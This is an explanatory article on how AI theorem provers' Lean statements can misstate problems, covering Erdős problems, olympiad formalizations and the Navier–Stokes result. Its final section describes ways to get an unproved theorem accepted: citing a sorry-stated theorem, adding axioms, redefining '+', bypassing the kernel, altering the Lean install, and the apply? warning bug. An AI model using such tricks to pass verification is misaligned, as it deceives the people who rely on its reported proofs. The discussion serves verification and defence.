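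AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover, partly makes up for the missing proofs. The project runs it on submissions before merging them and regularly on the rest of the collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. But AlphaProof exposes a faulty statement only if it can prove or disprove that statement, so a misformalized problem that is as hard as the intended one will probably go unnoticed.

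The project has corrected 291 misformalizations. It sorts them into six types within the three levels described earlier:

| Level | Type | Typical fault | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Misplaced brackets | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | Unexpected behavior of Lean's types or operations | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | Wrong quantifier or omitted hypothesis | 140 |
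| Underspecified | Implicit convention | Condition that the source takes for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | Change introduced when someone repeated the problem | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | Error in the problem itself | 1 |

Translation errors make up 87% of the corrections. Their share of all misformalizations may be lower, because they are usually the easiest to find. There are fewer corrections than the 511 merged fixes mentioned earlier, some of which may have corrected the same statement.

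An audit of 100 statements gives a better idea of how many errors remained. It found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had changed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than their sources. A prover could therefore get undeserved credit for at most three. But the sample contained no open problems, and only half of the statements were research results. The rest were test lemmas, basic facts about definitions and textbook exercises, which are easier to state correctly, so the error rate among open problems could well be higher.

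### Erdős Problem 124

On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) told the Lean forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 "all by itself" and asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first check that the Lean statement was right and that the literature did not already contain a solution.

The problem is about sums of distinct powers. A number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, for example, is a sum of distinct powers of 3, such as 10 = 9 + 1. Burr, Erdős and colleagues (1996), in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, considered what happens when several bases contribute to the same sum. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of the project's documentation, has their conjecture and a later version side by side. The 1996 conjecture is as follows:

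- Let k ≥ 1, and let 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ be integers whose greatest common divisor is 1, with Σ 1/(dᵢ − 1) ≥ 1. Does every sufficiently large integer equal a sum Σ cᵢaᵢ, where each cᵢ is 0 or 1, and each aᵢ is a multiple of dᵢᵏ that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base dᵢ?

Two problem collections that Erdős wrote alone, and that came out in 1997 after his death, have a different version:

- Let 3 ≤ d₁ < d₂ < … < dᵣ be integers with Σ 1/(dᵢ − 1) ≥ 1. Does every sufficiently large integer equal a sum Σ cᵢaᵢ, where each cᵢ is 0 or 1, and each aᵢ uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base dᵢ?

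In the 1996 version, the smallest power of d that a sum can use is dᵏ. The 1997 version omits k, which matters because the smallest power is then d⁰, so every base can contribute a 1.

With the 1s available, the problem follows from a result that J. L. Brown published in 1961. Brown's criterion concerns a list of positive integers in increasing order, possibly with repeats, that starts with 1. If no term exceeds the sum of all the terms before it by more than 1, then every positive integer is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once. This works because, if the earlier terms produce every number from 0 to their total S, adding the next term t to those sums produces every number from t to S + t. Since t is at most S + 1, there is no gap between the old sums and the new ones.

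The bases 3, 4 and 7 only just satisfy the condition in the conjecture, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In order, their powers begin like this:

| Next power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 49 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of earlier powers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 42 | 69 | 118 |

Every power in the list is at most 1 more than the sum of the powers before it. To see this, let N be any power in the list, and for each base d, let dᵐ be the smallest power of d that is at least N. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). For the bases 3, 4 and 7 together, the sum is at least (N − 1)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6) = N − 1, as Brown's criterion requires. The same calculation works for any bases that satisfy the condition, so it proves the whole 1997 version, and for every positive integer rather than just the large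 ones.

The argument from Brown's criterion does not prove the 1996 version. With k = 1, the list for the same bases begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and neither 5 nor 15 is a sum of distinct terms from it. The criterion no longer applies because the list does not start with 1.

Aristotle proved the 1997 version. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement initially had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not need it. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle, describing the Lean statement as "a faithful formalization of (a strengthening of) the conjecture" stated on the website. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that Aristotle had solved a "weaker version of the problem". These descriptions are compatible because Alexeev was comparing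 the Lean statement with the conjecture on the website, while Tao was comparing the 1997 problem with the original one.

In the discussion that Nguyễn began, Bloom accepted the proof as a correct solution to a problem that Erdős had posed in at least one source. He judged the problem to be about as hard as a competition problem and noted that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. He speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in the two later collections and misstated it. But the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which Bloom considered weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Whatever Erdős meant, a reviewer who compared the Lean statement only with the 1997 text would have had little reason to object.

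### Conditions that authors leave out

Problem 480 concerns an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n)

On paper, n cannot be 0. Lean gives 1/(√5 · 0) the junk value 0, and the left side is also 0 when n is 0, so the inequality holds for every m. A Lean version that mistakenly excludes m = 0 instead of n = 0 is therefore trivially true, but only because of this junk value.

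Problem 56 concerns sets of numbers from 1 to N in which no k + 1 elements are pairwise coprime, meaning that no two of them share a factor greater than 1. One such set consists of all multiples of the first k primes, and the question is whether it is always the largest possible. The statement needs the hypothesis that N is at least the kth prime. Without it, k = 2 and N = 2 give a counterexample: {1, 2} meets the condition because it has fewer than three elements, and it is larger than the set of multiples of 2 or 3, which is {2}. With the hypothesis, the answer is still no, but the counterexample that Ahlswede and Khachatrian found in the 1990s has k = 212. A prover given the faulty statement could therefore reach the correct answer without solving the real problem.

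Problem 728 is the table's only entry under "mathematical" errors. The problem is to find positive integers a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!, with a, b > εn and a + b > n + C log n for given constants ε and C. As written, it has the trivial solution a = b = n for any ε < 1 and large n, because both products equal (n!)² and 2n > n + C log n. The corrected version considers small ε and also requires a + b < n + C′ log n, for any C′ > C, which rules out this solution when n is large. In January 2026 Aristotle produced a Lean proof based on an argument from GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known.

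Attempts to formalize Problem 978 improved its informal statement. The original question was whether an irreducible polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients takes (k − 2)-power-free values f(n) for infinitely many n. A value is (k − 2)-power-free if no prime's (k − 2)th power divides it. If k is 3, no prime may divide f(n), so f(n) must be 1 or −1, which can happen for only a few n. If k is 5 and 8 divides every value of f, no value is cube-free. After several attempts at a Lean statement, the problem now requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that no prime's (k − 2)th power divide every value of f.

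### Nine statements, seven problems

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with Lean and AlphaProof. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran it on all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems then in *Formal Conjectures*. After each success, experts on the team checked that the statement captured the original conjecture. According to the abstract, the system resolved "9 of 353 open Erdős problems".

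The figure of nine counts statements, and some of these are parts or variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count seven problems and consider only four of them unambiguously resolved:

| Problem | What the system settled | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Two of three parts | No |
| 26 | A weaker conjecture by Tenenbaum, whose disproof also disproves the original | Yes |
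| 125 | The problem, with "density" as lower density | Yes |
| 138 | A variant that Erdős also posed | No |
| 152 | The problem | Yes |
| 741 | Both parts, with "density" as upper density in the first | Depends on "density" |
| 846 | The problem | Yes |

The word "density" has several meanings. The natural density of a set of positive integers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. If this limit doesn't exist, the set has no natural density, but it still has an upper density, the largest value that the share keeps coming close to, and a lower density, the smallest such value.

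The answer to the first part of Problem 741 depends on the definition of density. The question is whether a set A can always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, such that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density, given that A + A, the set of sums of two elements of A, does. AlphaProof Nexus first disproved this for natural density, which exists only if the share of integers up to n that lie in the set approaches a limit as n grows. The team then changed "density" to "upper density", and the system proved that the split is always possible. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the version with lower density is still open.

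Problem 125 needed a similar change but causes less trouble. The question is whether the set of sums a + b has positive density, where a uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The system proved that the set's lower density is 0. Its natural density, if it exists, must then also be 0, so the answer is no under either reading.

Sometimes the person who posed a problem can clarify what it means. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list asks whether two classes of functions on a finite group are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample for the complex case on a group with three elements, and the system proved that it works.

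Tsoukalas and colleagues also had an AI system formalize 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The encyclopedia lists the first terms of each sequence, so before trying a conjecture, the prover had to show that the Lean definition produced the first few. It then proved 44 conjectures, and people checked that each of those statements was correct. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) reused all 492 statements without further review and reports that language models resolved 147. He expects that some of the statements are misformalized and that these are probably easier to solve. This makes the 147 less reliable as a count of new theorems, though it's still useful for comparing models.

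### How Bloom chose the FrontierMath statements

For the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom started from the 652 open problems on his website and chose ones whose solution, if a person found it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 Lean statements covering 65 problems. Fifty of the statements come from *Formal Conjectures*. Where that collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the one that best represented it. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom checked each against the original problem. The paper does not describe a similar check of the 50 existing statements.

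When a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom picked the one he thought best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. The benchmark version of Problem 138, about van der Waerden numbers W(k), is whether the kth root of W(k) grows without limit. AlphaProof Nexus had already proved that the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit, but that proof does not count as a solution here.

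The benchmark accepts only a proof of a statement or its negation, so the Hadwiger–Nelson problem also had to be changed. The problem asks for the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate statement for each.

In the main run, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and four other models resolved none. Even with carefully chosen statements, Lean may certify less than a proof contains. Problem 74 concerns graphs in which every subgraph with n vertices can be made bipartite (colorable with two colors) by removing at most f(n) edges. The conjecture is that, however slowly f grows to infinity, some such graph needs infinitely many colors. GPT-6 Astra disproved it. Because the conjecture covers every f, one exception disproves it, and the Lean theorem establishes only that an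 exception exists. Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the argument works when f(n) is roughly log n / log log n, which is a more informative result, but Lean did not check it.

### Statements fixed in advance

A formal statement written before anyone has a solution can make a surprising claim easier to check, because nobody chose its definitions to suit a particular proof and other people have had time to find mistakes. It may still misstate the problem, as the 291 corrections make clear.

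According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map from n-dimensional space to itself has a polynomial inverse if the determinant of its matrix of partial derivatives is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. A formal proof then confirmed the counterexample against the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*. Anyone with computer algebra software can also check the result without Lean, by calculating the determinant and verifying that the map sends two different points to the same place.

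Alpöge also announced a positive answer to the Hopf problem, the question of whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. With such a structure, each small region of the sphere can be described by three complex coordinates, and the changes of coordinates where these regions overlap are complex-differentiable. No short calculation can confirm the answer, so the formal proof matters more here. Alexeev's Lean proof also uses a statement that the project had written before the announcement.

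### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI solved

For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for a proof of any one of four statements, which Charles Fefferman set out in the official description of the problem:

| | Fluid fills all of space | Flow repeats periodically in space |
|---|---|---|
| With no external force, every suitable smooth starting velocity leads to a smooth solution for all time | A | B |
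| For some smooth starting velocity and some smooth external force, no such solution exists | C | D |

OpenAI's proof of finite-time blow-up includes an external force on the fluid, so it establishes C and D. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI's Lean theorem uses the project's existing statement, with changes only to imports, attributes, namespace and notation. A reader who trusts the original statement therefore has much less to compare, but the imports still matter because they supply the definitions.

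This is a solution to the prize problem under the official description. Fefferman himself included the force in alternatives C and D, so it is not a loophole that the formalizers introduced. He explained that the four alternatives were meant to give solvers reasonable leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. The force must be smooth and fade rapidly over time, so a solver cannot simply build the blow-up into it.

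Still, A and C could both be true, because A covers only fluids without an external force, while C needs just one combination of starting velocity and force that leads to a breakdown. The same is true of B and D. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves open whether a fluid without an external force can blow up. Anyone who took "the Navier–Stokes problem" to mean that question does not yet have an answer, even though the Lean statement is faithful to the official one.

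## How statements were set for olympiad results

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students receive six problems in ordinary language. A prover such as AlphaProof needs these problems written in Lean, and in 2024 and 2025 the companies that tested such provers on the contest wrote the Lean statements themselves. Their medal-level scores therefore depend on whether those statements matched the original problems and how much of each solution they revealed.

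### AlphaProof in 2024

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six olympiad problems in 2024. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, graded the solutions and awarded 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

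For training, DeepMind used a fine-tuned Gemini model to translate about a million informal problems into formal statements, which AlphaProof practiced proving and disproving. An unfaithful translation is still a precise claim, so even if it is false, a prover can learn from it by finding a disproof that the kernel accepts. Jason Rute notes in Myers's forum discussion *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025) that many provers practice disproving for this reason.

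Trivial statements are less useful for training, and Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) describes a filter that keeps only sufficiently nontrivial proofs. If the source includes an informal proof, a judge also removes formal proofs that don't match it.

A translation error matters more in the contest itself, where a false translation would lose the prover up to seven points and a weakened one could earn it points for an easier problem.

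### Finding the answer and proving it

All three problems that AlphaProof solved ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. (⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to an integer.) The answer is the even integers, and a Lean statement can include it:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
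      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
    = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

The prover then has to show that even integers work and that nothing else does. If α = 2m, the sum is 2m(1 + 2 + … + n) = mn(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Any other α equals 2m + ε for some integer m and some nonzero ε with −1 < ε ≤ 1. The 2m part always contributes a multiple of n, so it is enough to find an n for which the sum with ε in place of α is not a multiple of n:

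- If ε = 1, take n = 2. The sum is 1 + 2 = 3.
- If 0 < ε < 1, take the first n with nε ≥ 1. The earlier terms are 0 and the last is 1, so the sum is 1, and n is at least 2.
- If −1 < ε < 0, take the first n with nε < −1. The earlier terms are −1 and the last is −2, so the sum is −(n + 1), and n is again at least 2.

Lean users call a statement that includes the answer "easy mode". Including the answer gives away little in this problem, because trying a few values of α soon suggests the even integers. It gives away more in Problem 6, which calls a function f from the rationals to the rationals aquaesulian if, for all x and y, f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). In *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024), the task is to show that there is an integer c such that f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values for every aquaesulian f, and to find the smallest such c.

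The obvious example, f(x) = x, gives only the value 0. The smallest c is 2, and proving this requires a less obvious function, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is an integer and −2 otherwise. A solver who knows that c is 2 knows that some function gives two values and that none gives more.

AlphaProof did not receive the answers, though some readers thought it had because DeepMind's published theorems include them. Eric Wieser, who works at DeepMind, confirmed in his forum discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024) that AlphaProof's version of Problem 1 had a blank after the equals sign. The team also prevented the prover from filling the blank with anything that would change the equation's type, a risk similar to the one in `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`.

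Rute describes how AlphaProof filled in the missing answers. Gemini suggested answers, which the system translated into Lean and tried to prove or disprove. It usually disproved wrong answers quickly. For example, the answer "all integers" to Problem 1 fails at α = 1 and n = 2.

Many other provers had an easier task because they were given the answer and only had to prove it. In the discussion that Myers began in July 2025, Oktai Tatanov pointed out that PutnamBench had separate leaderboards for results with and without the answer supplied, and that the leaderboard for results without it was empty. CombiBench had results for provers that had to find the answer, and Kimina-Prover's developers trained it to do so.

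### Answers that restate the question

Leaving the answer blank creates another problem. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, recommends a separate definition for the answer. For Problem 1, it would be:

```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry
```

The theorem is then that the set in the question equals `answer`, and the prover has to replace both this `sorry` and the one in the proof. But the prover could define `answer` by copying the set from the question. The theorem would then be that a set equals itself, which `rfl` proves. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but nobody would have learned which numbers work.

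A harness could reject exact copies of the question, but a prover could reword it, for example as "all α for which each sum leaves remainder 0 when divided by n". Requiring an answer that Lean can compute would exclude legitimate answers involving real numbers such as √2. Myers knows of no general automatic test and wants a person to judge each answer. *Compfiles*, a catalog of competition problems in Lean, has a checker that makes this easier by printing the submitted answer. For a 2022 olympiad problem that asks for a function, it prints 1/x, which a reviewer can assess without reading the proof.

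*Formal Conjectures* originally marked the blank with `answer(sorry)`. It now uses a `@[question]` attribute and a separate answer definition like Myers's, because this works better with external checking tools. If a problem asks for the smallest n with property P, the prover must supply a number. Lean would still accept `sInf {n | P n}`, which means "the smallest n with property P", if the prover showed that such an n exists. Yes-or-no questions avoid this difficulty because the project states the proposition itself, with no blank, and a solver proves or disproves it.

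In Myers's forum discussion *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025), Wieser proposed writing the whole question as a function of its answer, so that `Question X` means "X is the correct answer". Two people could then prove that their translations are equivalent before either knows the answer. Myers replied that this works directly only if both translations use the same type for the answer. It also doesn't stop a prover from choosing a trivial X.

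### Two gold-medal scores in 2025

Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's Seed-Prover each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have earned a person a gold medal. People translated the problem statements into formal language for both systems.

| | AlphaProof, 2024 | Aristotle, 2025 | Seed-Prover, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in Lean | 3 | 4 | 4 |
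| Solved by a geometry system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Geometry system | AlphaGeometry 2 | Yuclid-based solver | Seed-Geometry |
| Author of the statements | People, by hand | Harmonic, by hand | Human experts |

All five problems outside geometry that year asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. A language model with programming tools proposed candidate answers for Aristotle. One was c = 4 for Problem 3, which asks for the smallest constant c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every function f of the kind the problem defines. Harmonic published its formal solutions on GitHub, so anyone can compare the statements with the contest paper.

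Harmonic emphasizes that people formalized only the problem statements. Aristotle broke its informal proofs into lemmas and translated those itself, often with mistakes. These mistakes are much less dangerous than one in the problem statement, because the final proof still has to establish the statement that Harmonic wrote. If a mistranslated lemma is false, Aristotle cannot prove it, and if it is true but irrelevant, it does not help prove the main theorem.

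The geometry results depend on different software. *Seed-Prover* (2025) says that ByteDance built Seed-Geometry because Lean lacked sufficient support for geometry. It reports that Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2 within two seconds of receiving a human-written formulation. *Aristotle* also describes a solver that works outside Lean, though Harmonic still required a machine-checked solution. For these problems, readers must trust the geometry program and its input language instead of Lean's kernel. By Myers's count, Mathlib already had every definition needed to state the 2025 geometry problem.

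The two companies could have used the same Lean statements. Myers had prepared some, and the organizers were willing to provide a Lean version. In *formal-imo (discussion)*, Myers (2025) reports that the AI groups either did not know about the offer or preferred to write their own statements. He also reports that no group he knew of wanted to attempt geometry in Lean. He had warned in July that teams with formal results would deserve criticism if they did not agree on a common version of the statements.

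Even faithful translations can differ in difficulty. Problem 1 in 2025 was about lines through points with integer coordinates, and Ralph Furman wondered in the July discussion whether a version with natural numbers would be easier to solve than one about points in the plane. If so, two provers' results on that problem could differ partly because of the translations.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal scores in 2025, but their proofs were in ordinary language, so they needed no formal statements and human graders checked them. The questions about authorship, answers and geometry apply to later formal attempts, such as *AxiomProver at IMO 2026*, a report cited in *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026).

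### Proposed conventions

The earlier *IMO Grand Challenge* called for an AI system that could win a gold medal. The system would receive each problem in Lean and return a proof that the kernel could check within ten minutes. The organizers promised to seek broad agreement on a standard for encoding the problems. In January 2025, Myers published his own conventions, which he stressed were personal suggestions. He wants developers to know the rules well before a contest so that they can write practice problems in the same style.

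Myers's basic rule is that a formal statement should include everything contestants must prove but leave out anything they must discover. A theorem with two parts needs both, and "if and only if" needs both directions. He also wants statements to avoid junk values. If a hypothesis contains a division, the translation should add the assumption that the divisor is not zero. If the conclusion contains a division, the solver should have to prove that the divisor is not zero. But he allows expressions that give the right result anyway, such as n(n − 1)/2 for natural numbers, which is correct at n = 0 even though Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0.

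Problem 6 from 2024 could be misformalized by using Mathlib's function `Set.ncard`, which counts the elements of a set but returns 0 if the set is infinite. A statement that only required the count to be at most c would let a prover skip the proof that f(r) + f(−r) takes finitely many values. AlphaProof's version avoids this by also requiring the set to be finite.

For problems about games, Myers requires that a strategy use only information the player has. In Problem 5 from 2024, a snail named Turbo tries to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns that hides 2,022 monsters. Hitting a monster ends an attempt, and the task is to find how many attempts Turbo needs to be sure of crossing. The answer is 3. If a formal strategy could depend on where the monsters are, the answer would be 1, because at least one column has no monsters and Turbo could walk straight down it.

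Myers also disagrees with DeepMind about definitions. His version of Problem 6 would give "aquaesulian" its own Lean definition. DeepMind put everything into one theorem, which takes an arbitrary property called `IsAquaesulian` and a hypothesis that specifies which functions have it. The two versions are equivalent, but DeepMind's style becomes awkward when a problem needs several linked definitions. Myers blames it for the fact that DeepMind did not have a formal statement of the Turbo problem ready on the day the problems arrived. A mistaken hypothesis can also introduce a contradiction, which an ordinary Lean definition cannot do, and the theorem is then vacuous.

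*The formal-imo benchmark*, Google's collection of past olympiad problems, keeps DeepMind's style because that style is closest to miniF2F's. Its statements include the answers, marked with `answer()`. One problem from 2012, about a guessing game with a liar, has a placeholder instead of a statement. In the discussion of the benchmark, Wieser said that getting this statement right was not worth the time. Myers thought that stating the problem would take an hour or two with separate definitions.

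Each statement still needs to be checked, even when it follows conventions. Myers wrote Lean versions of the other candidate problems for 2024 before that year's contest. When he released them a year later, he warned in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (Myers, 2025) that he had not carefully checked them. He left out geometry because Mathlib lacked too many of the needed definitions.

### Disputes over the original wording

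For older problems, it can be unclear which wording the formal statement should match. The olympiad's official website has retyped versions of many papers from before 2006, sometimes with changes. Problem 5 from 1971 asks for a proof that, for every positive integer m, there is a finite set of points in the plane such that each point in the set is at distance 1 from exactly m others. The website's wording allows the empty set as a solution. David Renshaw noticed this in the discussion of Myers's conventions, and Myers found a scan of the original English paper, which includes the word "non-empty". The omission goes back at least to a book from 1978.

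The 1962 inequality, of which miniF2F has two versions, has a similar history. According to a wiki of competition problems, the outer square root in Harmonic's version was in the original, but Myers could find no evidence for this. The root is also missing from his earliest source, a Hungarian journal from September 1962. Wieser recalled a talk that first presented the problem as a misformalization and later as one whose original wording nobody remembers.

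## Ways to get an unproved theorem accepted, and the tools that stop them

A harness can report an unproved theorem as proved even when its formal statement is faithful. In all the cases below, the kernel works correctly, and the fault lies in the harness or in the rest of Lean, which controls what reaches the kernel and what the user sees afterwards.

### Assuming the result

A benchmark file usually states its problem as a theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof, and Lean makes that theorem available to everything later in the file. If the harness leaves it there and requires a second theorem with the same claim, a prover can cite the first and finish in one step, without a warning. Stating the problem with the keyword `proof_wanted` prevents this. Mario Carneiro suggests another way in *A better Lean checker*, a forum discussion begun by Rute (2025). The benchmark can define the claim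 as a named proposition, such as `RiemannHypothesis`, and require a theorem of that type. Defining a proposition doesn't assert that it is true, so the prover has no earlier theorem to cite.

A prover that can edit the file can also declare any axiom it needs. The axiom report lists the new axiom, so this works only if the harness doesn't check the report. The harness can't always ban all axioms, because some CombiBench problems came with their own. For those problems, it has to distinguish the problem's axioms from any the prover added.

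### Changing what the statement means

Lean looks up the meaning of `+` in an "instance" registered for the type of the numbers. In Rute's example, a file registers multiplication as the addition operation for natural numbers. The theorem 1 + 0 = 0 is then easy to prove, since 1 × 0 = 0. The file builds without errors, the axiom report is clean, and Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. A file can change notation in the same way. One Lean user made the text `Real.sqrt` stand for the function that returns its input, and proved that √2 = 2.

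In *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, a discussion started by Limperg (2023), Kevin Buzzard argued that notation tricks are not a serious worry for Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement stays short even if the proof runs to a million lines. Eric Wieser replied that tricks with instances are harder to spot, because the line that changes the meaning of `+` could be anywhere in the million lines, and the full record of how Lean chose its instances is often thousands of lines long.

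Geoffrey Irving and Martin Dvořák sketched a remedy for theorems whose statements are as elementary as that of Fermat's Last Theorem. A skeptic imports the suspicious theorem, then defines the natural numbers, addition, multiplication and powers from scratch. The skeptic proves that these match those in the imported theorem and derives Fermat's Last Theorem for the new numbers. If `+` had meant something else in the imported theorem, the proof that the operations match would fail. Doing the same for Guu's theorem about the Monster would be a large project.

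### Avoiding the kernel

Lean has a debugging option that switches off kernel checking, but a file can also bypass the kernel without that option. Lean keeps a record, called the environment, of the definitions, axioms and theorems available so far. A theorem normally enters the environment only after the kernel has accepted its proof, but Limperg wrote a short command that added a bogus proof of `False` directly. Later theorems could use this proof because Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked. Buzzard then printed the axioms of one such theorem, and the list showed no sign of the bogus proof.

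Carneiro explained that this was impossible in Lean 3, where the environment was a C++ object that Lean programs could not edit. In Lean 4 it is ordinary data that they can edit. Arthur Adjedj wanted users to be able to add theorems only through the kernel. Wieser pointed out that the route around the kernel exists so that Lean can save an environment to disk and load it again without rechecking everything. He also noted that a faulty tool could add an unchecked theorem by accident. Lean's developers preferred to have a separate program recheck the results. Within a day of Limperg's post, a prototype was sending every theorem through the kernel again, and it rejected the false one.

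Code that a file runs during the build can also do lasting damage. In the discussion that Rute began, Niels Voss described a file that alters the Lean installation so that it accepts certain proofs from then on. It is less clear whether a prover would learn to do this. Thomas Zhu thought it very unlikely because the training data would contain no examples. Alex Meiburg objected that any large language model has seen Lean code that calls the operating system. A model might start by calling Python for some arithmetic and later "fix" a failing test the same way. Zhu accepted the objection, but Meiburg saw no need to worry until a prover had made such a call at least once.

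### The `apply?` bug

The tricks so far need code that would look odd in a proof. The best-known failure, in DeepSeek-Prover-V2, involved only ordinary tactics.

When `apply?` finds no library lemma that finishes the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, so that the user doesn't get an error about a goal they are still working on. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced how the warning disappeared:

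1. Lean has a special "synthetic" `sorry` for places where something has already gone wrong. Code that inserts one is supposed to report an error first, and Lean then hides later error messages that contain it. `apply?` inserted a synthetic `sorry` without reporting anything.
2. The same proof mentioned a universe level that did not appear in the theorem's statement. (Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts types to avoid paradoxes.) This is an error, but its message contained the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hid it.
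3. The hidden error still stopped elaboration. Lean never reached the next step, which would have added the theorem to the environment and issued the warning.

The build succeeded with no errors or warnings, but the theorem did not exist. Any later line that used it failed with "unknown identifier". Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, therefore called this a user-interface bug, not a soundness bug. The form that appears in DeepSeek's proofs affected Lean versions up to 4.12. Zhu found a variant that still worked in the then-current release, which version 4.20 fixed.

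One of the three affected proofs is for a 2005 Putnam problem. An n × n matrix has entries 1 and −1 and mutually orthogonal rows, and some a × b submatrix consists entirely of 1s. The task is to show that ab ≤ n. DeepSeek's proof converts ab and n to cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, and then back with `Cardinal.toNat`. This conversion introduces the stray universe level. The step between the two conversions amounts to ab ≤ n, which is the whole problem, and the proof leaves it to `apply?`. The proof never uses the orthogonality of the rows. The other two proofs are for a 2007 Putnam problem about counting pairs of polynomials and a miniF2F problem about nonnegative numbers whose product is 1.

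### How people found it, and what happened to the scores

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) had printed both Putnam proofs in an appendix as successes. Its 671-billion-parameter model solved 49 PutnamBench problems. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 that the large one had missed, and the paper described the small model's use of cardinals as "skill discovery". The scores already contained a hint that something was wrong. When the models wrote proofs without reasoning first, the small one solved 23 problems and the large one 16. Reasoning first helped the large model a great deal, but the small one then solved only 11.

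The paper came out on 30 April 2025. The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion begun by Jiang (2025), that both appendix proofs used `apply?` and otherwise seemed to prove nothing of substance. One user ran all the published miniF2F proofs through Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and reported no problems, because his check relied on the missing warning. Others suspected that the cause was the program that passes proofs to Lean, or a limit on how many messages the editor displays. On 2 May, Zhu posted a two-line "proof" of `False` that got past the editor, the build and lean4checker, a tool described below. Lean's developers had a fix three days later.

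By then the doubts had spread beyond the forum, and InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, as saying the discussion suggested that "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense". This was wrong for the main score. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, checked all 49 proofs with a stricter tool, SafeVerify, and every one passed. The score still fell to 47, because two of the Lean statements were much easier than the original problems and the model did not solve the corrected versions.

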